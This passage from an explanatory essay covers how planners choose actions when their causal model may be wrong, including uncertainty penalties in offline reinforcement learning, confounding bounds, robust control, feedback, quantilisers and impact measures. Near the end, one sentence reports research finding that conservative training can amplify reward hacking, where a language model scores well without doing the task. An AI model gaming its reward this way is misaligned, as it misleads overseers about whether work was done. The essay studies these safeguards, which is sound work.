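experiment 1    randomise B and D    observe A and C
experiment 2    randomise C and D    observe A and B
experiment 3    randomise nothing    observe all four
```

For every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and only observes the other. If the observed variable responds, the randomised one affects it. If it doesn't respond but the two are linked in the third experiment, the link may run the other way or through another variable, and the remaining data show which.

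The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no bias in which cases enter the data, and that each experiment is large enough to give exact answers. In a later paper, *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt argues that if there may be hidden common causes, experiments on one variable at a time can't identify the structure in general. Researchers must then either assume something about the form of the relationships or run many experiments that each control a large number of variables. Manheim's claim is therefore too strong as a general statement, but reasonable for someone who wants the complete diagram and can assume very little.

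A planner usually doesn't need the complete causal diagram. To decide whether to water, it needs to know the effect of watering on the crops, which a randomised trial measures whatever the rest of the diagram looks like. The planner can also test several actions at once by tossing a separate coin for each one every week. Each week then provides evidence about all the actions, so estimating ten average effects takes hardly more weeks than estimating one, provided the other actions don't add much variation to the outcome.

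Harm from a combination of actions is harder to detect. Suppose fertiliser and extra water each help the crops but together damage the roots. If each were tested separately, both would look beneficial. If a separate coin flip decides each week whether to use each one, a quarter of the weeks include both, so the damage can show up. With ten actions chosen this way, harm that requires all ten together would appear in only one week in 1,024.

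Even then, a planner with one plan to test doesn't need all 1,024 combinations. It can randomly assign fields to either the whole plan or current practice. This requires only two combinations, and the result includes the effects of any interactions within the plan. The result applies to that plan under the conditions of the trial. To predict the effect of a different plan, or of the same plan on different soil, the planner again needs some information about why the first one worked.

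## How to choose actions when the causal model may be wrong

A planner often has to act before anyone can correct its model. Several decision rules limit the damage a wrong model can do, but most come from research on noise and limited data, and some fail when the model is confounded. The second farm is a useful test because the fitted line predicts a gain of 0.86 from using half a unit less water, but the crops actually get worse by 0.5.

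### Penalising uncertainty

Two methods from 2020 became the pattern for planners that learn from a fixed set of records. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

```
penalised reward  =  predicted reward  −  λ × u
```

Here u is an estimate of the model's error for that situation and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error, and λ is large enough to cover the greatest loss in value that a wrong next state could cause, then a policy's true value is guaranteed to be at least as high as its penalised value.

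Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide situations and actions into known and unknown ones:

```
model's error is certain to be at most α   →   use the model's prediction
no such certainty                          →   go to HALT and lose κ at every later step
```

In MOReL, a single step into an unknown region ends the plan by sending the planner to HALT, an imaginary state with no exit. MOPO instead penalizes uncertainty, so a planner can briefly cross an uncertain region if the reward outweighs the penalty.

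Penalties work well against errors caused by scarce data. In the earlier example with a hundred untried irrigation schedules, the program almost always chose one worse than the farmer's usual schedule. If it subtracts two standard deviations of the error from each untried schedule's score, it chooses a worse one only about 13% of the time.

Later methods keep the idea but change how the planner applies it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops an imagined plan when it enters an uncertain region, which is equivalent to MOReL without the large negative reward. *WOMBET* (2026) applies the penalty while replanning at every step and proves a lower bound like MOPO's. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests the penalty on a simulated four-legged robot. A larger λ narrowed the gap between the imagined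 reward and the reward obtained in the simulator, but it also lowered the imagined reward. Without a penalty, the robot's policy visited more of the situations where the model was uncertain.

All these guarantees depend on u being large wherever the model is wrong. Nobody can measure the true error in advance, so builders estimate it, usually by training an ensemble of models on the same records and measuring how much they disagree. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the resulting policies worse.

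On the second farm, the estimate is wrong in the most harmful way. Every member of the ensemble learns a slope close to −1.73. Let u be the standard deviation of the members' predictions for the effect of reducing water by half a unit.

| Weeks of records | u | Actual error | λ needed to stop the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.043 | 1.36 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0043 | 1.36 | 200 |

With more data, the ensemble members' predictions agree more closely on the wrong answer, so the disagreement penalty shrinks even though the error remains. If the planner has to choose between half a unit more and half a unit less, both options have the same penalty, so no value of λ changes the choice.

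### Disagreement between possible worlds

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, measure a different kind of disagreement. They define a compatible world as a complete account of the hidden factors, the behaviour policy and the outcomes that would produce the same records. They then split the variance in a policy's estimated value into three parts:

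```
total variance  =  randomness of outcomes within a world
                +  uncertainty about that world's parameters
                +  disagreement between compatible worlds
```

They call the last part delphic uncertainty, and it remains even with unlimited data. An ordinary ensemble measures only the middle part.

One world compatible with the second farm's records has no hidden factor and a true slope of −1.73. In another, heat drives both the watering and the crops, and the true slope is 1. Using half a unit less water improves the crops by 0.86 in the first world and harms them by 0.5 in the second. If the planner gives the two worlds equal weight, the average gain is 0.18 and the variance between worlds is about 0.47. If it subtracts λ times this variance from the average gain, any λ above 0.4 stops it from cutting the water, however many weeks of records it has.

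Pace and colleagues train several models, each with its own hidden variable, to reproduce the recorded actions and outcomes. The models differ in architecture and in their prior assumptions about the hidden variable. The method then lowers each action's value by the variance between the models' estimates of it. This improved the learned policies on a simulated sepsis-treatment task, and Pace and colleagues also tested the method on real health records.

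The size of the penalty depends on which worlds the builder's models happen to include, because the second farm's records are compatible with any slope if the hidden factor can be as strong as necessary. If the models all leave out the true world, the penalty gives no protection.

### Bounding the effect of a hidden confounder

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume the worst about whatever the records don't show. For a single decision, their lower bound on the value of an action is

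```
P(action) × average reward when it was taken
   +  P(other actions) × lowest possible reward
```

In FuzzyBear, an agent that could see the bear and was right 90% of the time hugged half the bears and earned an average of 0.85 per hug. Assigning the lowest possible reward, −0.5, to the other half gives a lower bound for hugging of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.175, which is below the true average of 0.25. A planner that compares this bound with the correct value of staying home, 0.6, will stay home.

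For a sequence of decisions, the formula also assumes that every action the agent didn't take would have led to the worst next state. Li and colleagues built this rule into DQN, the learning algorithm used in Ashton's barometer experiment. They tested it on Atari games in which the demonstrator saw the whole screen and the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. The learner couldn't see the opponent, so central shots looked better than they were. Ordinary DQN never learned to play well from these records. Across twelve games, the cautious version consistently did better than ordinary DQN wherever the hidden part of the screen mattered.

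The bound is often too wide to settle a choice. Hugging could be worth anything from 0.175 to 0.925, and running from −0.25 to 0.5. Ranges calculated this way overlap for any two actions in the same situation. A planner that picks the highest lower bound tends to favour actions the demonstrator took often. However, penalising rare actions is not enough on its own. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) finds that conservative Q-learning, a standard method that penalises them, can't handle hidden confounding.

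Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by limiting how strong the hidden factor can be. In one common version, the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of the recorded action by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding. The records from FuzzyBear then give these lower bounds for hugging:

| Γ | Lowest value of hugging compatible with the records |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
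| 5 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.25 |

The true Γ is 9, because the overall odds of a hug were 1 to 1 but the odds for a teddy were 9 to 1. The builder doesn't know this, but can calculate that the case for visiting the forest fails once Γ exceeds about 4.3. The builder then has to judge whether the agent could have known something that changed its odds of hugging more than fourfold, as an agent standing in front of the bear obviously could.

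*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) calls the choice of this limit an important unresolved issue. The policy it recommends stays the same for limits from 1.5 to 4, and reporting this is more useful than reporting the result for a single limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting an evaluation with a wide range until someone collects data that resolve the confounding.

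The ranges widen quickly over several decisions, because a factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions can compound to about 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis care and to a trial with autistic children. With Γ above 5, the analysis could still show that one policy was better if only one decision was confounded, but it stopped being informative at a Γ of about 1.5 when every decision was confounded.

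When the records contain indirect measurements of the hidden factor, the planner may not need to plan for the worst case. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses such measurements to recover the expected rewards. The measurements must contain enough information to distinguish the hidden factor's values.

### Acting less

The economist William Brainard showed in 1967 that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly an action works should usually do less of it. Suppose the outcome is b × x, where x is the action, and the planner wants it to equal y\*. It believes that b has an average of b̄ and a variance of σ². The expected squared miss is

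```
E[(b·x − y*)²]  =  (b̄·x − y*)²  +  σ²·x²
```

The last term grows with the action, because a larger action multiplies any mistake about b. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives Brainard's rule:

```
x  =  b̄·y* / (b̄² + σ²)
```

With b̄ = 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a target of 10, the planner should choose an action of 10/1.25 = 8. The expected outcome is then 2 below the target, but the expected squared miss is 20, compared with 25 for an action of 10.

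The rule helps only if σ² includes uncertainty about causes. On the second farm, the standard error of the slope after 10,000 weeks is about 0.009. With this as σ and a target of improving the crops by 1, the planner cuts the water by 0.58 units, almost exactly as much as it would with no uncertainty. If it instead gives equal weight to slopes of −1.73 and 1, it cuts the water by only 0.18, and the crops get worse by 0.18 instead of 0.58. The planner stops cutting the water only if it assigns hidden heat a probability of at least 63%. Brainard's rule can shrink an action to nothing, but it never reverses the direction implied by the average slope.

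### Preparing for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process is a planning problem with a set of possible models instead of one. The planner picks the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

```
choose π to maximise  [ lowest value of π over all models in the set ]
```

Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the standard methods of planning for the worst case in 2005. These methods let the worst case differ for each situation and action, so a planner can work backwards one step at a time.

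Suppose a pump earns 1 a day at its slow speed and 1.2 at its fast speed, and the best estimate of the daily risk that it breaks permanently is 1% at either speed. With an effective horizon of 11 days, the slow speed is worth 10 and the fast speed 12. The risk at the slow speed is known from long experience to be between 0.9% and 1.1%, but the risk at the fast speed could be as high as 4%. In the worst case, the slow speed is worth 9.9 and the fast speed 9.4, so a robust planner runs the pump slowly.

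Whether this helps with confounding depends on how the builder chose the set. If the set contains only slopes within sampling error of −1.73, the planner on the second farm still cuts the water. If it contains every slope from −1.73 to 1, any change could do harm, so the planner leaves the watering alone. The bound Li and colleagues use is a robust decision process whose set allows for hidden confounders.

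The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a different version for policymakers who distrust their models. An imaginary opponent disturbs the economy to make the policymaker's result as bad as possible, but pays a price for each disturbance. Suppose a drought will worsen the crops by 10, each unit of water makes up for 1, and water has a cost of its own:

```
loss                      =  (10 + w − x)²  +  x²
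planner minimises, opponent maximises   loss  −  θ·w²
```

Here x is the amount of water and w is the opponent's disturbance. A lower θ penalizes disturbances less and makes the planner more cautious. For any x, the opponent's best disturbance is w = (10 − x)/(θ − 1), which is larger when the planner leaves more of the drought uncorrected. With θ = 2, the planner's best choice is 6.7 units of water.

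| What the planner doubts | Water applied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 |
| The effect of water (Brainard, standard deviation 0.5) | 4.4 |
| The size of the drought (Hansen and Sargent, θ = 2) | 6.7 |

The two rules disagree because they deal with uncertainty about different things. A larger action adds risk when the planner is unsure what its own action does, but removes risk when the planner is unsure what else will happen and the action reduces exposure to it.

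Planning for the worst case instead of the average also changes which action is chosen. In Brainard's example with a target of 10, suppose b is between 0.5 and 1.5. An action of 10 misses by at most 5, while Brainard's choice of 8 could miss by 6, so a worst-case planner chooses 10. But if b could range from −0.5 to 2.5, every action could make matters worse, so the worst-case planner does nothing. Brainard's rule, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, still recommends about 3. A worst-case planner can therefore take a larger action than Brainard's rule recommends when only the size of the effect is uncertain, but a smaller one when the sign is uncertain too.

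Hansen and Sargent suggest setting θ so that the disturbed model would be hard to tell from the original in a sample of realistic length. This keeps the planner from guarding against absurd disturbances, but it also tends to exclude severe confounding. The old records can't rule out a model with the opposite slope, but that model predicts very different results once the planner sets the watering itself, so it would be easy to tell from the original.

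Planning for the worst case can also prevent learning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that has data on one option, which pays off half the time, and no data on a second. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the planner always takes the familiar option. A planner that averages over the possible models instead tries the unfamiliar option early in a run of 100 choices, then keeps the better of the two. This risks a small loss for a much larger possible gain.

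Ni and colleagues turned this idea into a method that is competitive with leading cautious methods on 33 sets of simulated records, with the best published results on seven. It did best on poor-quality records, where the demonstrator's habits were least worth keeping. But its possible models are an ensemble trained on the same records, so on the second farm none of them would have a slope near 1.

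### Replanning with feedback

A planner with feedback acts, measures the result and plans again. Suppose it tries to correct all of its remaining error each time. The true gain b is the effect of one unit of action, and the planner estimates it as b̂.

```
correction   =  error / b̂
new error    =  error − b × (error / b̂)  =  error × (1 − b/b̂)
```

The error shrinks whenever b/b̂ is between 0 and 2.

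| True gain / believed gain | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Shrinks |
| 1 | 0 | Disappears in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | Overshoots, then shrinks |
| 3 | −2 | Overshoots and grows |
| −1 | 2 | Doubles every step |

A planner can therefore misjudge the size of an effect by a large factor and still reach its target. If it gets the sign wrong, each correction pushes the outcome further away. The engineer who fitted a line to a controller's records believed the gain was −2 when it was 2. Replanning with that model turns an error of 1 into 1,024 after ten steps. On the second farm, the error grows by a factor of 1.58 at each step.

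Smaller corrections let the planner tolerate a larger error in the size of the gain, but they don't fix a wrong sign. If the planner corrects only a tenth of the error each time, the multiplier becomes 1 − 0.1 × b/b̂, and the planner can tolerate a true gain up to 20 times the believed one. With the wrong sign, the multiplier is 1.1 instead of 2, so the error still grows, but only to 2.6 times its original size after ten steps. The extra time is useful if someone is comparing each predicted change with the actual one, because a wrong sign makes the actual change go in the opposite direction. Weather can hide this for a while. On the second farm, it takes about 18 weeks of data before a half-unit cut and 18 weeks after it to put the planner's prediction two standard errors from the real effect.

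Recent work on robots and simulated control supports frequent replanning, though in settings where the sign of an action's effect is seldom in doubt. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) presents a planner that plans three steps ahead, carries out one action and then replans. It takes five candidate plans from a learned policy and improves each by following the model's gradient, with a small penalty for uncertainty. It uses 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the sampling planner it replaced. On 24 simulated tasks, it significantly improved on the policy that supplied the candidates and could outperform the sampling planner. The training data came from the learner's own actions, so the experiments don't test a model confounded by what a demonstrator knew.

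The planner also counts rewards beyond the three steps, because it adds a learned estimate of all later rewards to the end of each plan. Spieler and Behnke cite evidence that the system they built on overestimates these values. A safe horizon keeps plans short so that less model error accumulates, but shorter plans rely more on the final estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps and less than 1% after 500. Ni and colleagues found that without a penalty, training on short imagined sequences failed because of such overestimates, while sequences of 64 to 512 steps worked. They still cut a sequence short when their models disagreed too much.

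### Staying near familiar behaviour

A planner can limit the harm from its own mistakes by choosing among actions that people already take. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise version, the quantiliser, in 2016. It starts from a familiar policy, such as the farmer's usual range of schedules, and works as follows:

1. Rank the familiar policy's actions by predicted value.
2. Keep the best actions that together make up a fraction q of that policy's choices.
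3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how often the familiar policy picks it.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

```
expected cost of the quantiliser  ≤  (1/q) × expected cost of the familiar policy
```

Suppose a farmer picks at random among 1,000 schedules, one of which would ruin the farm, a loss of 100. The farmer's expected loss is 0.1. If the model wrongly ranks that schedule first, a planner that takes the top schedule loses 100. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 picks at random among the top 100, so its expected loss is 1. This is at most ten times the farmer's expected loss, regardless of why the model was wrong. The bound weakens over repeated choices, because ten separate choices with q = 0.1 could make a harmful sequence 10 billion times as likely as it would be if the farmer chose at random each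 time. A planner should therefore quantilise over whole plans.

The guarantee can be misleading if the familiar policy relied on information the planner lacks. For example, the familiar policy in FuzzyBear could be the agent that is right 90% of the time, with the loss of 0.5 from hugging a grizzly as the only loss counted. A planner that can't see the bear can copy how often the agent hugged, but not when it did so.

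| Policy | Visits that end in hugging a grizzly | Expected cost per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded agent | 5% | 0.025 |
| Planner that copies how often the agent hugged | 25% | 0.125 |
| Quantiliser with q = 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |

The quantiliser keeps only hugs because the model gives them the higher value. Someone who took the cost from the records would expect at most 0.05 per visit, a fifth of the actual cost. The mathematics is correct, but it compares the quantiliser with the blind copy, whose cost nobody has measured. A builder should either give the planner the missing information or let someone who has it reject the planner's choice.

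Keeping a language model close to a reference policy may not always protect against reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score without doing the task well. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training can amplify reward hacking when training continues online.

### Does minimising impact help?

Another proposal is to have the planner choose plans that it predicts will achieve the goal and change little else. Manheim argues that this can't fix causal mistakes, because the planner predicts a plan's impact with the same wrong model it used to make the plan. He adds that people who approve plans by looking at the projected outcomes will miss these mistakes too.

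A penalty on side effects doesn't help when the model is missing the path that leads to them. A planner that irrigates from the salty well predicts no change in salt, so the penalty doesn't discourage the plan. The Chinese planners who left insects out of their model would likewise have predicted little impact from killing sparrows beyond the grain they expected to save. If the model includes a side effect but misjudges its size or direction, a penalty on any predicted change would still discourage the plan.

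The best way to guard against a wrong model is to limit the action instead of its predicted effects. A builder can restrict an irrigation planner to one field, a tenth of a unit of water, or a change that someone can undo within a week, and can check each of these limits without the model. If harm grows in proportion to the action, a tenth of the action does a tenth of the harm, whatever the model left out. The quantiliser's bound also doesn't use the model's predictions of harm.

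Physical limits on a planner's actions still require some causal knowledge, though less than predicting every side effect. Releasing one pair of rabbits on an island is a small action whose effects keep growing, and a slightly higher dose can cross a dangerous threshold. People need to know that a system doesn't behave in these ways before they treat a small action as safe. Manheim's objection therefore defeats impact measures calculated from the planner's own model, but not physical limits set by people who understand the system well enough to know what is reversible.

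| Error | Strategies that help | Strategies that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Few records of an action | Uncertainty penalties, robust planning | Taking the highest predicted value |
| Right sign, wrong size | Feedback, Brainard's rule | Full corrections when the true gain is more than twice the believed one |
| Wrong sign from a hidden confounder | Confounding bounds, disagreement between compatible worlds, strict limits on the action | Ensemble penalties, feedback, Brainard's rule with only sampling error |
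| Unexpected disturbances | Feedback, Hansen and Sargent's robust control | Acting less |
| Missing side effect | Small, reversible actions; quantilisation if the familiar policy rarely caused the harm | Penalties on predicted impact |
| Familiar policy used information the planner lacks | Supplying the information, or a veto for someone who has it | Copying the policy, quantilisation judged by recorded costs |
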